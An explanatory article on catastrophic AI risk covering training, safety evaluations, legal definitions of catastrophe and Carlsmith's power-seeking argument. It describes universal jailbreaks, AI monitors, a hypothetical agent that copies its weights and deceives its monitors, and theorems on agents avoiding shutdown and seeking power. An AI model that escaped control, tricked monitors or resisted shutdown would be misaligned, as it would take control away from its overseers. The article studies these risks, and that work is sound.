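# Catastrophic risks from advanced AI and whether safety evaluations can detect them

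## How advanced AI systems are built and tested for danger

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause, or help people cause, mass death or harm on a similar scale. Researchers and governments discuss three broad routes to such harm. People could misuse the systems, for example to make weapons, the systems could act outside human control, or power could shift more slowly as AI takes over work and decisions that used to need people. One of the main practical responses so far has been the safety evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. Developers rely heavily on these tests when deciding whether a system is safe enough to use or sell. Whether the danger is real and whether passing a test is good evidence of safety are separate questions, but both depend on how the systems are built.

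### Training

The advanced AI systems discussed here are general-purpose models such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. Each is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are gibberish. Developers then adjust the weights in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey whose writing team included more than 100 independent experts, describes in order.

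The first stage is pretraining, which for text means learning to predict what comes next. A training program feeds the network a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the program adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable. The program repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Predicting the next line of a chemistry textbook is hard without some grasp of chemistry, and the same is true of computer code and legal contracts. Pretraining therefore gives the network broad knowledge, some of it dangerous. Developers can remove part of the dangerous material from the data beforehand.

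Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but is not yet much of an assistant. In the next stage, post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and the training program changes the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes the score reflects the preferences of human raters. For mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check that the answer matches the correct one or that the code runs correctly.

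Developers use the same tools for safety training, rewarding the model for behavior such as declining to help with a weapon or admitting a mistake. A built-in weakness of all this training is that it strengthens whatever behavior earned the score. If an answer that only looks honest to a rater scores as well as an honest one, the training cannot favor the honest one.

This is also why developers cannot look up a model's abilities or aims in its code. A programmer can read an ordinary program to find out what it will do, but the people who build a neural network write only the arithmetic and the training procedure. Two models can share that code and still differ enormously in what they can do, because their weights differ. Those weights are billions of numbers, with no labels to show which ones produce a knowledge of organic chemistry or a tendency to flatter users. Interpretability researchers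 try to work out what the weights compute, with partial success. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists poorly understood inner workings, and abilities that sometimes emerge unpredictably, among the main technical obstacles to managing risk. For now, developers find out what a new model is like mostly by giving it tasks.

### Agents and written reasoning

A model by itself takes in text, images or sound and produces output. To make it an agent, developers wrap it in software called a scaffold, which connects it to tools such as a web browser, a memory or a computer's command line. The scaffold gives the model a goal, and the model outputs a command, such as one to open a file. The scaffold runs the command and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next command. This cycle repeats until the task is done or time runs out, and it can continue for hours or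 days without human input.

A model's weights are stored as a file, so a developer with enough chips can run thousands of copies of the model at once, on separate jobs or as a team. Any bad tendency that training left in the weights is present in every copy.

How well an agent performs depends on the scaffold as well as the model. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, gives results on a public set of software engineering problems. In late 2024, the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best model with a minimal scaffold. The gap has since shown signs of closing, though AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had begun to matter less or the problems had become too easy. Either way, a test result applies to a model in a particular set-up. Elicitation is the work of finding the set-up that brings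 out a model's full ability.

Most leading models now also write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the effect with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives high up until ground and stays dry until drowned. A model without written reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and defended the answer. A reasoning model first listed several candidates, including a pencil, a candle and coffee beans, compared each with the clues, and settled on the coffee bean.

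Older models could write out their steps when asked, but *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that developers train reasoning models explicitly to reason at length before they act. Text that an older model writes on request is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as any other answer, so it is weaker evidence of how the model reached its result. With reasoning models, there is more hope that the text is part of how the model reaches its result, though it is still output and not a direct record of the computation inside the network.

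### Safeguards

Developers put several layers of protection around a model. The simplest is refusal, where the model declines a request because safety training made declining the likely response. Filters are separate programs that scan what users send and what the model returns, and block harmful content even where the model would have complied. Developers can also restrict who gets access. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

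Refusals and filters mostly guard against what users ask for, while monitoring deals with what an agent does. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies as things a monitor should catch. An alarm can trigger an automatic block or human review. Agents produce far more activity than people can read, so developers typically use another AI system to review an agent's actions and written reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Written reasoning matters so much for safety partly because monitors use it.

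Some of these layers disappear when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. Users of such an open-weight model can run it unmonitored and remove its safeguards more easily.

### Three kinds of evaluation

A capability evaluation measures what a system can do when it tries. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, tests agents on software tasks. The emptysqua.re blog post *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes one harmless task, making a Python program run faster using a graphics chip. The task takes a specialist about eight hours.

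A propensity evaluation measures what a system tends to do when it has a choice. In June 2026 AISI published one called RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when someone asks. It imitates the ways real users ask, in five languages, in text and in speech. All the leading models are able to say they are AI, so the test measures how often they do. Counting the behaviour can be the hard part. When AISI measured how often models tried to cheat in its tests, it built an automated monitor to detect the attempts and checked it against cases people had identified by hand. The monitor can still miss some, so AISI treats its counts as a lower bound.

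A safeguard evaluation measures how well protections against misuse hold up under attack. AISI's testers try to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, and record how long it takes them. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time rose from minutes to several hours between two models released six months apart, roughly a 40-fold improvement, for certain categories of malicious request. AISI found a way past the safeguards in every system it tested, so the time taken has been a more useful measure than whether the safeguards held.

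The three kinds of evaluation support different arguments for safety. If a system cannot do a dangerous thing even with good elicitation, its propensities and safeguards hardly matter for that danger. Once it can, a developer who wants to call it safe has to rely on evaluations of its safeguards against misuse and of what it might do unprompted. Safety arguments depend more on these two kinds of evaluation as models grow more capable.

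### From task to score

METR's measurement of time horizons shows how an agent evaluation works from start to finish. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR tests models on over a hundred diverse software tasks. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and METR uses their times to measure difficulty. METR then places the model in a scaffold, gives it a task, and lets it work. The model gets about eight runs at each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, because an agent may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. Each run counts as a success or a failure. AISI generally repeats its own tasks ten times.

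The last step is to fit a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. In its usual form the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log₂ t))

where t is the time a person needs, p is the agent's chance of success, and the fitting procedure chooses a and b to match the recorded runs. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p equals one half, which happens where log₂ t = a/b.

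With invented values of a = 2.1 and b = 0.7, and t in hours, the 50% horizon is 2³, or 8 hours. The same curve gives an 80% chance of success on tasks that take a person about 2 hours, and about a 20% chance on tasks that take 32 hours. An agent with a "time horizon of 8 hours" therefore has only a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person 8 hours. The figure describes the difficulty of the task, and the agent may finish much sooner or not at all.

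In METR's original paper, the time horizon was doubling about every seven months; more recent reporting puts the doubling time at four months. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress on some abilities is still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Progress is weaker on work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This fits what reinforcement learning is good at, since an automatic check can score a program but not a research direction.

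On tasks where success is easier to check, the strongest systems already do work that few people could. Anthropic reports that before the release of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, the model helped its engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, designed three working electronic devices from scratch, and solved two open problems in black hole physics. It also took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Systems of this class browse the internet, write and run code, work alongside other agents, and speed up research on AI itself.

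### Who evaluates, and when

Developers do most of the testing, and they start before training ends. During post-training, they typically alternate between adjusting the model and testing it until the results meet their specifications. Most testing used to happen just before release. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that several of the practices for managing them have not kept up with this change.

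One such early moment is when a company first lets its own staff and systems use a new model. The public cannot see this internal use and outside researchers know little about it, yet the agents involved may have access to the company's code and computers. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), the main oversight of internal use now comes from AI monitors, often built from the developer's own models. It proposes that independent evaluators work inside the developer and test its safety claims. Apollo Research, the evaluation group behind the proposal, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

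METR has already worked with a high level of access at Anthropic, on terms that limited what it could publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore cannot check much of METR's reasoning.

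Before release, developers compare their test results with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which their published safety frameworks call for more protection or a halt. Government institutes often test systems then too. AISI has studied more than 30 leading systems since November 2023 and works with a US counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. AISI gets access before release, so it can report problems while the developer can still fix them.

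Oversight continues once a model is in use. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists monitoring behaviour during use and investigating incidents as tasks that follow the pre-deployment audit. Developers can act on what they learn by retraining or withdrawing a model that runs on their own computers, but once they have published a model's weights, they cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

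## What counts as a catastrophe and as a pathway to one

Whether an evaluation can detect a catastrophic risk depends partly on which harms count as catastrophic, and definitions vary widely. California's legislature set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, while OpenAI set it at thousands. Some philosophers reserve their gravest category for events that permanently ruin humanity's future, which might exclude a war that killed a billion people.

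### The definitions and their numbers

California enacted SB 53, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI law. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model (one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations) will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

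- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commits a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

If a person directs a model through a cyberattack step by step, the attack has human oversight, so on a plain reading it falls outside SB 53's list, however much damage it does. The law also excludes lawful federal government activity and information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere.

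New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same definition and numbers. The governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Neither law counts a fall in share prices as a loss of property, so an AI-triggered crash that took $500 billion off the stock market would not by itself meet the billion-dollar threshold.

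The figure of 50 was a late change. An earlier draft of SB 53, which the California State Assembly analysed, set the threshold at more than 100 people. The RAISE Act had the same threshold when New York's legislature first passed it, according to the Kiowa County Press. The findings at the start of SB 53 give no reason for choosing 50, and it is probably best read as a threshold that legislators had to set somewhere.

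The European Union's AI Act defines its main category, "systemic risk", without a casualty figure. The European Commission's *Article 3* describes it as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and that impact must be able to spread at scale. A voluntary Code of Practice adds detail. Its safety chapter, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as concentration of power.

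In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI treats harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The financial threshold is more than a hundred times California's. OpenAI tracks an area of ability most closely only if there is a plausible causal pathway to severe harm, the ability can be measured, the outcome is out of reach without frontier AI, and the harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

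OpenAI also uses the lower threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for complying with the new laws. The document covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses, and notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophe differently. When it published the document on 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was on the way, but on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI still applied the existing version to a new model.

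Philosophers set a much higher threshold, which they meant to apply to asteroids and pandemics as well as AI. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković use the term for risks of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. They admit that this is vague, but say that a disaster with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage is too small to count, while one with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses is big enough. Bostrom's narrower term, existential risk, dates from a 2002 paper and covers the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction as well as a collapse of civilisation or a dystopia from which people could never recover.

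Bostrom and Ord call a catastrophe existential only if the loss is permanent. If a pandemic killed a billion people and the survivors rebuilt, it would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

### Three hard cases

The definitions come apart on cases that are not a single large disaster.

| Definition | Many small harms | A near miss | Permanent loss of power, no deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
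| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Excluded unless they form one incident | Evidence of risk; a reportable incident mainly if the model deceived its developer | Excluded unless property losses pass $1 billion |
| EU Code of Practice | Can count | Evidence that signatories must consider | Can count |
| OpenAI's severe harm | The total may be large enough, but OpenAI does not track slow, fixable harms as closely | Evidence at most | Counts only through economic damage |
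| Global catastrophic risk | Counts if the total is global in scale | Evidence at most | Counts if well-being suffers badly enough |
| Existential risk | Counts only if the effect is permanent | Evidence at most | Counts |

If unsupervised AI systems stole $500 from each of four million people over a year, it would be unclear whether the $2 billion loss came from a single incident under SB 53, which does not define "incident". A court might well find that it did if one system ran the whole campaign. That would be much harder to argue if thousands of unconnected criminals each ran a copy of the same model, although the victims would lose just as much. The EU definition handles totals better because it includes a model's reach. But it covers only risks specific to the most advanced models, so it can exclude harm from an older, cheaper model that is widely used.

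Suppose an agent copies its own weights to an outside computer, and engineers find the copy an hour later, before it has done anything. This is a near miss. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but unauthorised access to weights and loss of control count only if they result in death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring can count without any injury, provided this happens outside a test designed to bring it out and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agent's escape could therefore qualify if it tricked its monitors, but not if it used a route nobody was watching. That distinction seems wrong, since a regulator would also want to know about an unwatched route. The EU Code has an explicit term for near misses and directs signatories to take them into account when they list risks and review their frameworks.

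In the third case, a small group or a set of AI systems takes over the world's major governments without killing anyone, and so thoroughly that no later generation could remove it. Ord considers this close to the worst possible outcome. Under SB 53 it is not a catastrophe unless it destroys or takes enough property, and even then a federal government that entrenched itself lawfully would be exempt. OpenAI's definition has a similar gap. The harm would be impossible to remedy, but the definition measures severity by deaths, grave injuries and financial damage.

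Legislators need a definition that a company's lawyers can apply to next month's release, and they can't apply "long-term potential" that way. But a company could satisfy both states' definitions, and OpenAI's, without having considered the outcome that Bostrom and Ord worry about most. So it makes sense to use "catastrophe" for harm on the scale of mass death or comparable damage, and "existential catastrophe" for extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future.

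### The parts of a pathway

A pathway, or threat model, is a chain of steps from an AI system's ability or behaviour to a catastrophe, and it has five parts. First, the system has a dangerous ability. Second, someone wants to use that ability for harm, or the system has an aim of its own that leads to harm. Third, there is an opportunity, such as access to the model and to a target. Fourth, the safeguards on the model fail, and so do ordinary defences such as backups and police. Fifth, the damage is large enough to count as a catastrophe.

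The EU Code has much the same parts under other names. It sorts the sources of systemic risk into capabilities, propensities, and a third group of "affordances" and other circumstances, such as a model's access to tools and the level of human oversight. Capability evaluations address the first part of a pathway, propensity evaluations address a system's own aims, and safeguard evaluations address some of the defences. No test of a model can measure how many people want to attack a power station or whether the local hospital has a working generator. That information has to come from other sources, and it matters just as much in estimating the risk.

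An invented example shows why. An extortion group might use an AI model to shut down a region's electricity in midwinter. An analyst makes these estimates for the coming year:

| Step | Probability, given all the steps above it |
|---|---|
| The model is able to run such an attack | 0.5 |
| A group decides to try | 0.2 |
| The group gets access to the model and a way to reach the network | 0.4 |
| The defences fail | 0.1 |
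| More than 50 people die | 0.25 |

The chance of a catastrophe by this pathway is the product:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.001

or one in a thousand per year. The word "given" is doing a lot of work. The 0.1 is the chance that defences fail against a group that already has a capable model and a way in. If the analyst used the failure rate against ordinary attackers instead, say 0.01, the answer would come out ten times too low.

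If the developer could completely block the group's access, the third factor would be zero and so would the product. In practice the group might switch to an open-weight model, so the factor would fall only from 0.4 to 0.3 and the product from 0.001 to 0.00075. Without the defences, the 0.1 would become 1 and the risk would rise tenfold to 0.01. If an evaluation proved that the model can run the attack, the 0.5 would become 1 and the estimate would double to 0.002, although the model would not have changed.

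A near miss is evidence about the probabilities used in this arithmetic. If the power goes out but returns before anyone dies, the first four steps have all happened. The analyst had put the chance of getting that far at 0.004 and should now suspect that this was too low.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a pathway can understate the risk. Splitting "the defences fail" into five stages and giving each a plausible 0.5 lowers the estimate from 0.1 to about 0.03, even though nothing in the world has changed. Almost anything looks improbable if the chain is long enough. Treating one pathway as the whole risk also understates it. Twenty independent pathways, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance per year, give a combined chance of 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2% a year. Multiplication also suits a sudden event better than a slow decline, where each harm makes the next more likely and there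 may be no single moment when the defences fail.

Even a good estimate does not settle whether the risk is acceptable. SB 53 does not define "material" risk either, so it is unclear whether a risk of one in a thousand per year would qualify. Company frameworks are no clearer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company got less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and the thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. OpenAI's figures make "severe" measurable, but they cover only the size of the harm, and a risk tolerance also needs a probability.

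### Why the classifications differ

Researchers have sorted AI risks in several ways. The lists differ mostly in which part of the pathway to catastrophe they sort by, though they can look like rival accounts of what might go wrong.

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside sort risks into four groups by cause: malicious use, caused by someone's intention; an AI race, caused by competitive pressure; organisational risks, caused by accidents and poor safety culture; and rogue AIs, where the cause lies within the system itself. Malicious use and rogue AI describe who or what has the harmful aim, while races and careless organisations are reasons why defences would be weak. One disaster can easily involve both, so the four groups are not separate pathways. The scheme is useful largely because each cause has its own remedy; better filters,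 for example, do little about a race between companies.

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's *TASRA* (2023) sorts AI risks by accountability, based on whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted as a unit, and whether they meant it. This gives six types. In the first, so many people built the technology that nobody in particular is responsible. In the second and third, the developers misjudged the impact, which was either bigger or worse than they expected. In the fourth, they knew about the harm and carried on. The fifth and sixth are deliberate use as a weapon, by criminals and by states. A rogue AI, meaning a system with aims of its own, has no separate type and goes under whichever one fits the people who built it. This is helpful for assigning blame but less helpful for designing a test.

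In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh classifies these risks by how the harm develops over time. Decisive risks end in an abrupt, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a very capable system. Accumulative risks build up through many lesser harms that weaken institutions, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Of these schemes, only Kasirzadeh's is built around accumulative risks, which a "single incident" rule leaves out.

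The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It summarises evidence for governments, so it includes harms well short of catastrophe, such as scams and unreliable answers. It uses "systemic" for the effects of widespread AI use on jobs and human autonomy. The term has a different meaning in EU law, which counts the risk of a model helping someone build a biological weapon as systemic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes that risk as malicious use.

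Suppose several companies cut their testing short to keep up with one another, and one of them loses control of an agent that does enormous damage. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside would classify this as both an AI race and a rogue AI. Critch and Russell would ask whether the company had foreseen the danger. Kasirzadeh would call the catastrophe "decisive" if the damage were sudden and final for humanity, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* would class it as a malfunction. None of these approaches is wrong, but they would lead an investigator to examine different things: the market, the company's records, the state of society beforehand, or the agent.

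A list of dangerous abilities and behaviours, like the EU's four, is the most convenient scheme for people who design evaluations because each item suggests something to test. But people tend to test only what is on the list. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks not yet identified.

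## The argument that AI systems could take power from people

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives the most carefully worked-out argument that AI systems could permanently take power from people. It concerns a single pathway in which people build capable AI agents whose goals differ from what their makers intended, the agents seek power because power helps with almost any goal, and people fail to get it back. It leaves out misuse by criminals or governments and any harm that does not involve AI systems seeking power.

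### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith split the argument that AI systems could take power from people into six premises about the years up to 2070, and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best people at some tasks that bring power (such as research, hacking or strategy), that plan towards goals, and that understand what power would do for those goals | 65% | 65% |
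| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
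| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Together, the premises gave a probability of about 5%. Carlsmith would have added one or two percentage points for power-seeking that does not fit the premises exactly, and warned against relying on the figure. Using low and high guesses for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and the central estimate itself varied between 1% and 10% depending on Carlsmith's mood.

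Premise 1 was a forecast in 2021. By December 2026 it is close to a description. Agents plan and act for hours, and the best models have solved open problems in physics. Someone who grants premise 1 and keeps Carlsmith's other numbers gets

0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.079

or about 8%. Granting premise 2 as well, which seems fair now that several companies compete to sell such agents, gives about 10%. The arrival of the technology therefore only doubles the estimate.

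Someone who gives each of the six premises a 90% probability gets 0.9⁶, or about 53%, for all six together, while someone who finds most of them about as likely as not gets a few per cent. Most of the disagreement is about premises 3 to 5. If the first two are certain and the last stays at 95%, the result is 69% with each of the middle three at 90%, and less than 1% with each at 20%.

Carlsmith's own estimate rose to above 10% in a note from May 2022. In November 2025 Carlsmith wrote, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, of a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are building destroys humanity's future. That claim is broader and has no 2070 deadline, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The post announced a move to Anthropic to help design Claude's character, but it also said that no company, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building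 systems much more capable than people. In Carlsmith's view, the best plan available amounts to getting lucky or getting weaker AI systems to solve the problem in time.

### Why an AI system would seek power at all

Two older ideas support premises 3 and 4. The first, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. For example, if a program is built to lose at chess, making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, and there is no reason to think it would eventually conclude that it should try to win. If the thesis is right, people cannot assume that an AI system will become kind merely because it becomes very capable.

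The orthogonality thesis is about which goals are possible in principle, but developers do not choose a system's goals at random. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the other things a mind could want. The thesis removes a reason to expect that intelligent systems will have good goals, but it does not show that a trained system's goals will be bad.

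The second idea is instrumental convergence, from Steve Omohundro's work in 2008 and Bostrom's in 2012. Whatever an agent's goals are, it will usually be more likely to achieve them if it keeps running, keeps those goals, improves its abilities and acquires resources. For example, an agent that has to fetch coffee cannot do it if someone switches it off. Bostrom inferred that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue these things, including agents whose goals are harmless in themselves.

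Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to turn this into mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Their model is a finite set of states, with a reward for being in each, and an agent that moves between them. They define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the total reward from the best plan starting at s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. Power in this sense is how well an agent can be expected to do from a given position when its reward function is unknown.

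Turner and colleagues proved that, under most ways of shuffling rewards among states, a position with more options has at least as much power as one with fewer. For example, an agent might have a choice between shutting down, which leaves it in one state forever, and entering a room with three states, where it can stay in whichever it prefers. If four different rewards are assigned to the four states at random, the highest lands in the room three times out of four, so three quarters of patient agents will avoid being shut down, even though none of them places any special value on survival. Based on such results, Turner and colleagues conjectured that these agents would tend to gather resources at everyone else's expense.

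### How far instrumental convergence goes

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would be useful for many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that many agents would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Only the third supports Carlsmith's conclusion, but most of the arguments establish the first. Money would be useful to nearly everyone, yet most people would not rob a bank even if they were sure of getting away with it, because they care about other things too.

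Thorstad also replies to the shutdown theorem by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and in each of which it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland has twelve states and the room still has three, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in twelve cases out of fifteen. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would then choose Dreamland and stay there forever. If that is true, adding a Dreamland is an easy fix for the problem. But the result seems clearly absurd, because any sensible agent would see the twelve states as much the same. If so, counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do, and the original result about shutdown is much weaker as a prediction. The theorem still holds for its model, but training does not assign rewards at random.

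Gallow objects to the argument but concedes more to it. Gallow considers what a superintelligent agent called Sia would probably do if her desires were chosen at random, and finds three biases. Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that lead to more choices later.

The third bias appears in a game where one prize is offered each day and taking it ends the game. With five prizes and no penalty for waiting, the chance that the first is Sia's favourite is one in five, so she waits four times out of five. This apparent preference for keeping options open doesn't always favour survival. In Gallow's variant, the safe option ends the game, while a round of Russian roulette leads to another choice if she survives, so the same bias makes Sia more likely to risk her life. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology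 or self-improvement. Even when a bias makes a choice more likely, that choice may remain unlikely: people asked for a number up to a billion may prefer 500,000,000 to 456,034, but hardly anyone picks either.

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute even the bias towards keeping one's desires. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), they argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, roughly because once an agent drops a goal, it no longer has that goal to fail at.

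In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney defends part of the original idea. Tarsney treats power as the range of outcomes, and of gambles over outcomes, that an agent can bring about, and proves that agents with random goals tend to favour more of it on several versions of this definition. But many pairs of options cannot be ranked by power. For example, with ten possible outcomes, option A might let the agent rule out one and leave the other nine equally likely, while option B lets it raise one outcome's chance to 3 in 12, with 1 in 12 for each of the rest. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the other nine should take A, which guarantees a good result, where B gives only an 11 in 12 chance of one. An agent that likes only one outcome should take B, which gives a 25% chance of getting it, against about 11% under A. Which option carries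 more power therefore depends on what the agent wants, but the argument was meant to work without assuming particular goals.

Near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, is an exception. It is attractive to nearly every agent of the kind Tarsney models, unless the agent can already expect to do well without it or would have to give up a great deal to pursue it. Instrumental convergence is therefore of little use for predicting the behavior of an agent among many rivals of similar strength, but a good deal more useful when an agent could plausibly gain near-absolute power. Tarsney does not claim that real systems will have random goals. More power for one agent also does not always mean less for another, though it usually does when they want different things and neither will give way.

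This leaves premise 4 weaker than Bostrom's early statements suggested. But Carlsmith's 65% assumes premise 3, so it applies to a world where developers already find it hard to build systems free of unintended power-seeking and where flawed systems look good enough to use, not to random minds. In such a world, a trillion dollars of damage is quite plausible. The theorems don't settle whether our world is like that, because it depends on what training does to real systems.

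### Whether people will build such systems and trust them

People used to object to premise 1 on the grounds that AI would never become capable enough. A more interesting objection is about speed. Many early accounts of AI takeover assumed that each improvement an AI system made to itself would help it make the next one faster, until it far surpassed people within weeks. Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) that there is little evidence for this. Good ideas get harder to find as a field advances, one slow step such as a physical experiment can delay the whole process, and large increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in performance.

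Those points count against a jump from human level to vastly superhuman ability within days. They count for less against steady rapid progress, since the time horizons METR measures have recently been doubling faster and AI now does part of the research. Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on such a jump either. He deliberately puts little weight on explosive self-improvement or on one system getting far ahead of all others, and his argument would still hold if progress took decades, though events would unfold more slowly. Speed does matter to premise 5, because a slower process gives people more time to notice and respond.

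The best-known sceptical position today concerns how AI spreads outside the laboratory. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) class AI with electricity and the internet, and reject the idea that it is a separate and possibly superintelligent species. They divide its spread into invention, innovation and diffusion. A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, illustrates these stages with law firms. A new language model is an invention, a better legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when firms widely adopt the tool. Diffusion is slow because organisations have to change how they work.

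The thesis casts doubt on premise 2 of Carlsmith's argument and on the later premises. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that a system will have to perform well in minor roles before anyone gives it a major one, so a system with bad judgement would fail early, when failure does little harm. In their view, even a capable system gets power only if people give it power, and people have commercial and legal reasons to be careful about doing so.

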